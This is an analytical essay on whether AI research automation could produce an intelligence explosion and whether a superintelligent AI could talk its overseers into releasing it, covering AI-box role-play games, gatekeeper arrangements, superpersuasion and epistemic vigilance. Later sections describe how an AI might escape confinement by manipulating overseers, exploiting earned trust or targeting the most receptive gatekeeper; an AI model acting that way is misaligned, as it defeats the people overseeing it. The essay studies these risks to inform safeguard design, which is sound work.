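There is some evidence that progress will stay gradual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 business executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Politics could slow progress further. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data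 centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Some participants thought an AI system able to automate AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the real world. If the second group is right, large effects elsewhere would lag behind automation inside AI companies, which would give governments time to respond.

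Slow adoption doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion, because AI companies adopt their own tools first and the software feedback loop can run even if hospitals and law firms don't change their habits. It also doesn't protect the first overseers, who work at those companies and already use the newest systems. The doubt about whether skill at AI research transfers to other abilities matters more for the control argument, because Toner and colleagues list persuading and manipulating people among the abilities that might not come with it.

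### Computing power for experiments

AI systems doing research would need computers to test their ideas, just as human researchers do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of computers, most of the new researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

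How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. Suppose that labour and computing count equally, and that AI multiplies the labour by 1,000 while the computers stay the same. Under a standard economic formula, research output rises about 266-fold if σ is 2, but doesn't quite double if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, output doesn't rise at all, because every experiment needs labour and computing in fixed proportions.

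*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, a measure of how easily labour and computing can replace each other, from how AI companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed. Its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and computing are strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing need not stop an explosion. The other model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, and it gives a σ of about 0.

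Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve the extrapolations. But better algorithms seem to help most when they run on a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that finds improvements of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems and only 1.5-fold for small ones. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of computers might therefore run out of algorithms it could use. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large systems because they were looking for them, in which case they would look for different ones if their stock of computers were fixed.

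A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare what they achieve, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Data

Language models learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues say the supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that outperforms them.

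AI companies have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts at problems and a computer can check them. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than one person could have made. Biology is harder because the answers come from slow and noisy experiments.

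The data bottleneck is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it, though the evidence is thin. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data, and others who find that better algorithms mainly get more out of existing data. Figures for what companies spend on data would help to decide between these views, but hardly any are public.

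### Tasks that resist automation

A few tasks that AI can't speed up could limit overall progress. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad uses this arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law in computer science, to argue against runaway progress. It rules out unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would still count as an intelligence explosion.

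The share of research tasks that only people can do could also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. In the model, better technology gets more research out of each unit of computing and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect is essential because greater efficiency alone would leave an ever larger surplus of the work AI can already do. The model doesn't account for shortages of computing for experiments.

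If the share of the work that AI can't improve doesn't shrink, progress could come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one step by a factor of a thousand but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. From outside, such a spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion until the easy gains ran out.

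Which tasks resist automation is mostly guesswork, but an experiment published on 10 August 2026 tried to find out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which an AI agent tackles the central question of an unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer. The experiment used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

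Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired crashed computing jobs and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first ideas also resembled those of the human authors. The agents went wrong when an idea didn't work. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based mostly on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

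The agents also had AI reviewers. The built-in one never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight. The agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats and never started over, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

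Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team disclosed that some of its members were already known for doubting that a runaway is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, which, according to Chan and colleagues, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

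AI-written papers have passed peer review elsewhere, but this is limited evidence of ability. Developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and when NeurIPS reviewed the same submissions twice, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. The shadow evaluations are a more careful test, and they suggest that in mid-2026 the obstacle was judgement about what to try next. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of AI progress depends on this kind of research. If Clark is right that most progress comes from making systems larger and fixing what breaks, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal.

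### Long training runs and the mathematical singularity

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a company can't study the finished model until then, however many AI researchers it has. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much this wait would slow an intelligence explosion. Companies can shorten it by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

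Ord shows that this kind of delay decides whether a model can have a true mathematical singularity. The usual growth equation treats improvement as continuous. In reality it comes in rounds, each of which takes some generation time and adds a finite amount to capability. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
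2. The gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

A finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity, so a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement. These fit into a finite period only if their lengths shrink towards zero fast enough. Rounds of 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on shrink too slowly. Their total length grows without limit, so they produce no singularity even if each round brings an enormous gain. Rounds of 1 year, ½ a year, ¼ of a year and so on add up to two years, so they produce a singularity even if each round adds the same small amount.

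In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a series, later used by Yudkowsky, in which successive doublings of computing speed take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so that speed reaches infinity at year 4. If no doubling could take less than three months, roughly the length of a long training run, speed would never become infinite.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished at year (no minimum) | Finished at year (three-month minimum) |
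|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4× | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8× | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16× | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32× | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64× | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 512× | 3.99 | 5 |

With the minimum, speed doubles five times by year 4, reaching 32 times its starting value instead of becoming infinite. After that it doubles four times a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, but it multiplies speed by 16 every year, and by year 10 the machines would be more than 500 million times as fast as at the start. The minimum therefore removes the singularity, but the machines would still speed up too quickly for anyone to keep up.

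A minimum generation time also affects more modest forecasts. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could become ten times faster in about 17 months. In their estimate, software quality doubles nine times, and the last doubling takes only about two weeks. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, software could never improve at more than 1.5 times its recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. To reach ten times the recent pace with three-month runs, each run would have to make the software about 100 times better. A tenfold acceleration therefore depends on much shorter runs or much bigger gains from each one.

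Ord expects progress in an intelligence explosion to start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI takes over the research and generation times fall. Once generation times can't fall any further, he expects growth to settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a tenfold speed-up with no change in the shape of the curve would bring a decade of progress each year.

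### Ceilings and measures

AI progress might level off at any of several points. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems. Well below that limit, silicon chips or neural networks might reach the best performance their basic design allows. The training data might lack information that nobody ever wrote down. An intelligence explosion could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI system that started it. Thorstad's physical objections, such as transistors being only about ten atoms wide, show that there is a ceiling but not that it is low. Ord argues that nobody should assume an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself.

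The choice of measure can also produce an infinite score that means very little. Suppose engineers rate a system by how long it works, on average, before making a mistake. If it becomes perfectly reliable, that score becomes infinite, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. Ord notes that METR's widely used measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete, behaves similarly. An infinite score would mean that the system was completely reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

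For the same reason, runaway gains in efficiency need not produce a superintelligence. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from training on problems with answers that a computer can check. If AI software became so efficient that computing was effectively unlimited, that would help enormously with these problems, but it might help much less where there is no reliable way to score an answer. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that improves broad capabilities too.

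### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate whether the loop can already sustain its own acceleration without more human staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In historical data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms appears to add about 4.5 points to a model's score. If the returns to research effort are 1, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort for progress to accelerate, or raise it by about 15% per point.

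The actual figure seems to be lower. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's generally available models gained 16 points. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues, who think the staff were probably too optimistic, concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger.

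This is the most direct quantitative evidence that a runaway has not already begun, but reasonable choices of input can give either answer. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The paper also lists a tenfold estimate, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure, if everything else stayed the same. Assuming a twofold productivity gain instead of a fourfold one would lower the 9% figure to about 4%.

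### How researchers divide

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate, much as the shadow evaluations later found.

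Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. They also see unreleased systems, which is an advantage. But people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

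The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews also predate most of the evidence from 2026.

More evidence may not resolve the disagreement. The CSET workshop found that the same observations fit rival views, because each side has assumptions that explain away awkward results. In 2025, for example, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that companies would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect runaway progress see evidence of it, while sceptics say that those were the easy tasks and that progress will stall.

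Toner and colleagues describe four ways the automation of AI research could go. It could compound into an explosion, or become nearly complete and then fizzle out because the research no longer yields enough. A few tasks could stay beyond AI and hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law. Or people could keep finding new kinds of work that progress depends on and AI can't yet do, so that research speeds up while people remain central to it. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed with people still directing the work, which is compatible with all four. After another doubling or two, only the fizzle would start to look unlikely.

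## The case that a superintelligence could persuade its overseers

Suppose that AI progress accelerates and a company has a system that outperforms every human scientist. The second half of the control argument says that this system could still be dangerous even if it could only talk and its overseers were free to ignore it. The best-known support for this claim is a series of role-playing games in which one person, playing the AI, tried to talk another into releasing it. The case depends more on three general arguments about what persuasion is, how people differ and how well they know their own minds.

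### Keeping the AI in a box

People proposed isolating dangerous AI before any AI was dangerous enough to need it. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine fast-thinking machines and use their results safely, and Vinge replied in 1993 that such a machine would find a way out. By 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who wanted to put the AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel for talking to its programmers, and release it only once they were convinced it was safe. This is known as boxing. The overseer at the other end of the channel is called the gatekeeper, and their refusal to release the AI is the only safeguard left.

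Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't matter how much security surrounds the box, because "Humans are not secure." In computing, a system is secure if no input from an attacker can make it do what its owner has forbidden. Text is an input to a human mind, and nobody has shown that human minds meet that standard. Yudkowsky thought that a mind faster and better than a person's could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, and so make the gatekeeper want to open the box.

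Yudkowsky's opponents said they could always say no, and that they couldn't imagine any words that would change their minds. This was a claim about themselves, so he could test it without a superintelligence.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself, in a private chat lasting at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand, as firmly as he liked, not to give in. Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, promising them $10 and $20 respectively if he failed. Both let him out. (*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a $20 bet in which the gatekeeper paid. Either way, the money was too little to matter much.)

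These two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future players, and said that he had followed its rules for the AI player in both games. Most of the protocol favours the gatekeeper, who may be illogical, drop out of character or refuse without giving a reason, and who has the final say in any dispute about the rules. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

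A few rules help the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up and can't destroy the AI before then. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one and decide what any test of it would find. The gatekeeper must also decide alone, without consulting a committee or real friends. A company with a dangerous system could easily have a committee decide instead, and Yudkowsky suggested committee versions for other people to try.

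People later began to offer Yudkowsky stakes of thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, for a total of three wins in five games. The gatekeeper who lost said afterwards that they had played out of curiosity about his methods, not for the money, and doubted that he could beat anyone with a real reason to hold out. His two defeats are consistent with that explanation, but two games are too few to rule out others.

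Other players have had mixed results. Justin Corwin also talked his way out in many games, but not all, according to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*. The pseudonymous player Tuxedage reported two games from 2013 in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage held out as gatekeeper in the first and won as the AI in the second, under modified rules that stopped the gatekeeper from browsing the web or answering everything with a single letter. The losing gatekeeper, SoundLogic, later decided that releasing the AI had been a mistake, but with a real system it would have been too late. Tuxedage had lost an earlier game as the AI, lost two more that September, and ended the year with three wins and three losses. Tuxedage thinks gatekeepers should win by default and that victories for the AI are the exception.

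*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game, in which Datawitch played the gatekeeper against a housemate called Ra, with no money at stake. Datawitch at first saw no point in playing because losing seemed impossible, but gave in after about four hours.

Hardly anyone outside the games knows how the AI players won. Yudkowsky's protocol lets players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. He wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would never have been persuaded. The rule does serve this purpose, since a different gatekeeper would have had a different conversation. But it also removes most of the experiment's value as evidence. One reader of Datawitch's account pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper was really persuaded, took a bribe or wanted to publicise the dangers of AI. A sensible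 compromise suggested in the same discussion is to have a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions about it. Something similar happened once, when someone who had read the log of the game between Tuxedage and SoundLogic confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

If the reports on the AI-box games are honest, a human persuaded several players, each in an evening, after they had said that nobody could. One such case is enough to refute a claim that strong, which is why Yudkowsky at first agreed to play only people who wanted to box a superintelligent AI and said they couldn't imagine it persuading them.

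The games are much weaker evidence of how often an AI would succeed, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, but they were volunteers from a small online community already interested in the dangers of AI. Unsurprising results may also go unreported. Two readers of Datawitch's account mentioned that they had won as gatekeepers, and one of them wondered how many others had never written it up. Another reader offered to stake at least $10,000 as gatekeeper against the AI player's $1,000, a good bet for any AI player with a better than one-in-eleven chance of getting out.

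It is harder to say whether the differences between the games and a real case would make a real gatekeeper more or less likely to give in. Every gatekeeper in the games knew that releasing a friend or a stranger from an imaginary box would hurt no one, and the essay *levels of superpersuasion* gives this as a reason to discount the results. But Datawitch points out that a real gatekeeper would have to resist for years of eight-hour shifts, against something far more capable than Ra. I think the first difference matters more for an overseer who believes the system is dangerous. An overseer who thinks of it as a useful product may feel that no more is at stake than the players did.

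### Social skill as a form of intelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which it could use to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. *Superintelligence 8*, an instalment of the reading guide to the book, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which is far more than an AI would need to talk one operator into one approval.

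Bostrom includes social skill in his definition of superintelligence, but he also argues that an AI could start without social skills and develop them. A system that was very good at AI research could improve its own ability to deal with people, just as it could improve its programming. On this view, an intelligence explosion would give the AI the persuasive power that the rest of the control argument depends on.

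Bostrom's view assumes that persuasion is mostly reasoning about what someone believes and wants and how they will respond, and that the AI could get enough practice. That practice may be hard to get, because a computer can't check whether a wary person has really changed their mind the way it can check a proof. A system could learn from its users or rehearse on simulated people, but those skills might not carry over to a trained overseer. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans on policy issues and charitable giving, which gives Bostrom's view some support.

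The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad ability from excellence at one kind of task, such as an IQ test. It also warns that strange mistakes don't prove a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A system's skill at proving theorems is therefore poor evidence of whether it is good at handling people.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, disputes the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom attributes human dominance to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity over other animals. Davis answers that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and brought no such dominance. Bostrom also compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse. An elephant is much cleverer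 than a mouse but has no special influence over its mind. The comparison is a useful warning, but an AI trained on human writing can talk to us, which an elephant can't do with a mouse.

### Combining the skills of many persuaders

Even the most gifted persuaders fail with most people. A cult leader who can get followers to give up their homes looks ridiculous to almost everyone else, as do many politicians and salespeople. But perhaps most people would yield to somebody. If so, a system with the skills of all these persuaders, and the judgement to choose between them, would succeed with far more people than any one of them could, even if it were no better than the best human at any single style.

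This argument is attractive because it starts from things people have already done. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Chris Voss, a hostage negotiator who convinced two armed bank robbers over the telephone to surrender. If a person can do that by voice alone, a text or audio channel is not obviously too narrow for an AI to persuade its overseers.

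Combining the skills of many persuaders helps more if they succeed with different people. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 10% of overseers. If their successes are independent, a system with all ten sets of skills could win over 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten succeed with the same credulous 10%, combining their skills adds nothing. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for any decision as serious as releasing a dangerous AI.

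The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't hurt later ones. But an overseer who noticed one attempt at manipulation would be on guard against the next, so the system would have to choose well the first time. The skills it copies from persuasive people would also have to work without those people. As *levels of superpersuasion* points out, Rasputin's influence over the Russian royal family owed much to their belief that he could heal their son. A machine can't recreate those circumstances by copying his conversation.

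How the safeguards are arranged may matter as much as persuasive skill. If five overseers decide independently and the 65% figure applies to each, the system gets out more than 99% of the time when any one of them can release it, but only about 12% of the time when all five must agree. Neither number is a forecast, because real overseers talk to each other, which could help them spot manipulation or help a bad idea spread. But the difference shows why the lone gatekeeper of the AI-box experiment is a poor model for a well-designed safeguard.

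### Weaknesses that people don't know they have

Yudkowsky declined to explain how he had won and told readers to "respect the unknown unknowns". Someone who can't think of an argument that would persuade them may have missed one that a more capable mind might find. Introspection can't rule this out, because people can't list weaknesses they don't know about.

Some of these weaknesses could be ordinary, such as a loyalty that someone has never had to test, while others could be far stranger. Researchers can make an AI model produce a chosen output by feeding it an adversarial example, an innocent-looking input designed for that purpose. *levels of superpersuasion* considers whether some sequence of words or sounds could do the same to a person. But adversarial examples are easiest to design with access to the model's internal numbers, and an AI has no such access to its overseer's brain.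 The essay *The Power of Intelligence* also argues that there are limits to how well any intelligence could predict what a human brain will do.

The argument undermines certainty that an overseer would resist persuasion, but it doesn't establish how likely a hidden weakness is, or whether an AI could find one from conversation alone. "Nobody can rule it out" is as true of a one-in-a-million chance as of an even one. The argument is much stronger as advice about design. An engineer who can't show that a component is secure doesn't let everything depend on it, even if nobody has broken it yet. That is a good reason not to rely on a single gatekeeper, whether or not the gatekeeper would give in.

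The arguments also support different amounts of persuasive power. *levels of superpersuasion* sets out a scale that runs from below the level of a decent salesman, through ordinary people and history's most charismatic leaders, to something like hypnosis and finally complete control of a person's behaviour. It puts the likely ceiling at an AI that is as persuasive as those leaders and can tailor its approach to huge numbers of people. An AI could get about that far by combining human skills, but going further depends on unknown weaknesses, for which there is the least evidence. This ceiling should only partly reassure overseers, because an AI wouldn't need hypnosis to get them to approve a plausible request.

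### The case since 2025

The sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is titled "We'd Lose" and covers how a conflict with a superintelligence would go. In its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, they write that a sufficiently smart AI "likely could" manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper, but that their case doesn't depend on it.

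*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that no way of confining an AI can be both safe and useful. Developers could bury the computers in concrete and never go near them, but then the AI would cure no diseases and invent nothing. To get anything out of it, someone, whom the book calls Alice, has to act on what it produces. If the AI designs technology that no human could have designed, Alice will have to carry out steps for it that she doesn't fully understand. She asked for its instructions and wants to follow them, so the AI doesn't have to overcome a firm resolve to refuse.

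Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies aren't trying to isolate their models anyway. They connect the models to the internet and to customers' email because that makes the models more useful and profitable. This is hard to dispute in 2026, so the sealed terminal of 2002 looks like a best case for overseers.

The argument that overseers must choose between safety and usefulness is overstated. A boxed AI could produce mathematical proofs for a computer to check, so nobody would have to trust its word or follow instructions they don't understand. The argument is much stronger for a new drug or machine, where the only real test may be to make it and see what happens.

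*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, argues that such an AI would persuade people through the trust it had earned rather than through salesmanship. An official whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right has good reason to believe it the next time, and colleagues who stop to check everything will fall behind. According to the essay, such an AI could probably convince most people of things that are "slightly crazy", such as that a loyal aide is secretly working against them, though not that 1 + 1 = 3. The equivalent for an overseer would be one bad request among hundreds of good ones.

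This route is more believable than a brilliant speech through a terminal, because it relies on a track record that a capable system would build up through its normal work. It also requires more to go wrong. The essay deliberately assumes that the AI is trying to deceive people, that other AI systems don't expose it and that nobody has taken precautions. It suggests some precautions, including having AI systems with conflicting goals look for each other's lies.

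Reviewers disagree about how much of the book's case to accept. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* complains that the book doesn't defend some of its assumptions properly, but accepts that people would lose to an AI that could do anything any human has ever done and carry out long-term plans, unless it specifically wanted them to live well. Such an AI could, by definition, persuade as well as anyone in history, so the concession leaves open whether real systems will reach that point. Lawfare is more doubtful, and says Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclusively settle three questions, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The doubt is fair on manipulation in particular, because the direct evidence the book's website offers for beating a paranoid gatekeeper is still Yudkowsky's $20 bet.

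## The case that persuasion has limits intelligence cannot remove

Most sceptics about superhuman persuasion accept that AI will become very good at talking to people. They doubt that a mind can talk people into anything just by being clever enough, because persuasion also depends on the listener, the circumstances and luck. If they are right, an intelligence explosion would improve a system's scientific ability much more than its power over its overseers.

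### No master persuader in history

If persuasive skill had no practical limit, a few people in history should have come close to persuading anyone of anything. Sceptics can't find a clear example. Famous politicians mostly rose to power once or twice, in one country and in a political climate that suited them, so timing may explain their success better than extraordinary talent. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. Sceptics also say that once trained salespeople reach a fairly low standard of skill, their results depend mostly on finding the right customers and approaching a lot of them.

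This argument relies on the idea of a skill ceiling, the level above which extra ability stops helping. The ceiling is very low in noughts and crosses, where a child can learn never to lose, and very high in chess. High ceilings seem most common where the rules are clear, luck matters little and results are easy to score, whereas politics and sales have none of these features.

The historical record is good evidence against anything like mind control. It is weaker evidence against AI being modestly more persuasive than people, because human persuaders work under limits that AI wouldn't share. A politician has one career, which leaves little time to repeat a success, and has to give millions of people roughly the same message. An AI could hold a separate conversation with each of them. It could also use the sceptics' account of sales to escape. If it needed only one approval, it could sound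 out every overseer and then ask the most receptive one.

### Epistemic vigilance

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether they come from preachers, politicians or advertisers. He attributes this to epistemic vigilance, the mental checks that people apply to what others tell them. His earlier review of the evidence, *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), reports that people compare a message with what they already believe, adjust their trust to the competence and goodwill of its source, and judge the arguments for it.

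Mercier set out the evolutionary reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. Chimpanzees, who have little reason to trust each other, generally ignore a person who points something out to them. Humans accept far more information from one another than other apes do, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely only because they check it.

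Mercier says tired or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds at all. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners, kept them awake and made them read Mao for hours, but converted hardly any of them. Even on a neutral question such as the length of the Nile, people who learn a stranger's estimate move only about a third of the way towards it. He therefore expects that if AI fills the world with slick but misleading arguments, people will mostly become more stubborn. That would be bad for public debate, but stubbornness would be useful in someone overseeing a dangerous AI.

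He also argues that attention limits what AI can do, since a brilliantly persuasive book changes nothing if only five people read it. This doesn't apply to overseers, whose job is to read what the system produces. The evidence on vigilance applies better, with important exceptions. Mercier says people check claims less carefully when little seems to depend on them, and little may seem to depend on an overseer's hundredth routine approval of the week. People also judge trustworthiness by cues that developed for dealing with other people. A long, patient answer from a colleague is a sign of effort and goodwill, but an AI can produce the same answer with almost no effort.

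Vigilance also doesn't protect people from arguments that only look good. Mercier's own experiments show that people will abandon a strong intuition about a logic puzzle once somebody shows them the right answer. This is sensible, but it means that a system able to construct convincing arguments for false conclusions could mislead them. A listener can't check thirty factual claims in a ten-minute conversation, and according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), the AI arguments that persuaded people most were packed with information and tended to be the least accurate.

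If true claims come with better arguments, it should be harder for AI to mislead people than to correct them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested this and found that vigilance did not stop AI from spreading false beliefs. An earlier *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday*, on the website Traditions of Conflict, takes a similar position on human deceivers. It agrees that people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

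### Evolution and the room above human skill

For a very long time, people who could win allies, calm rivals and attract partners probably had more surviving children, while the ability to prove theorems gave no such advantage. Natural selection should therefore have pushed human persuasion much closer to its limit than human mathematics, and some sceptics expect AI to surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. AI's recent successes in mathematics fit that expectation, but even if AI does surpass people at mathematics first, that wouldn't show how persuasive it could eventually become.

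*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replies that evolution rarely reaches a theoretical maximum and that there is no reason to expect it did so with human persuasion. The best talker in a village of 100 people will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Someone who had met only the villagers would set the limit of human charisma far too low. The group sees no reason to think that the best persuader so far marks the limit of what is possible.

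That reply shows that ordinary people are well below the limit, but it is less convincing about the very best persuaders, who might be close to it. A better objection is that selection acted on listeners as well as speakers, so human persuasive skill reflects a balance between the two rather than a limit on persuasion. Cheetahs and gazelles have likewise pushed each other to run faster for millions of years, yet a motorcycle on a good road can outrun both.

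Sceptics can fairly ask what advantages AI would have in persuasion that evolution couldn't give people, however useful they would have been. Plausible candidates include a memory for everything an overseer has ever written, expertise in every subject and unlimited patience. The evolutionary argument is still a reason to expect AI to have a smaller lead in persuasion than in mathematics.

### The power to refuse

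A listener can say no without giving a reason, walk away or ask a colleague. A more intelligent persuader may not be able to overcome these advantages, just as a stronger chess player can lose after giving away enough pieces.

A match in September 2008 shows the effect. The grandmaster Vadim Milov played eight games against Rybka, then the leading chess program, under three sets of conditions.

| Starting position | Games | Milov | Rybka |
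|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pieces | 2 | ½ | 1½ |
| Rybka without a pawn | 4 | 2½ | 1½ |
| Rybka without a rook, Milov without a knight or bishop | 2 | 1½ | ½ |
| Total | 8 | 4½ | 3½ |

Rybka was stronger than any human by then, but Milov beat it when it played with a modest handicap. Eight games is a small sample, and Milov was a world-class player. A much weaker player would have needed a larger handicap, and a handicap large enough to beat one program may be too small to beat its successor.

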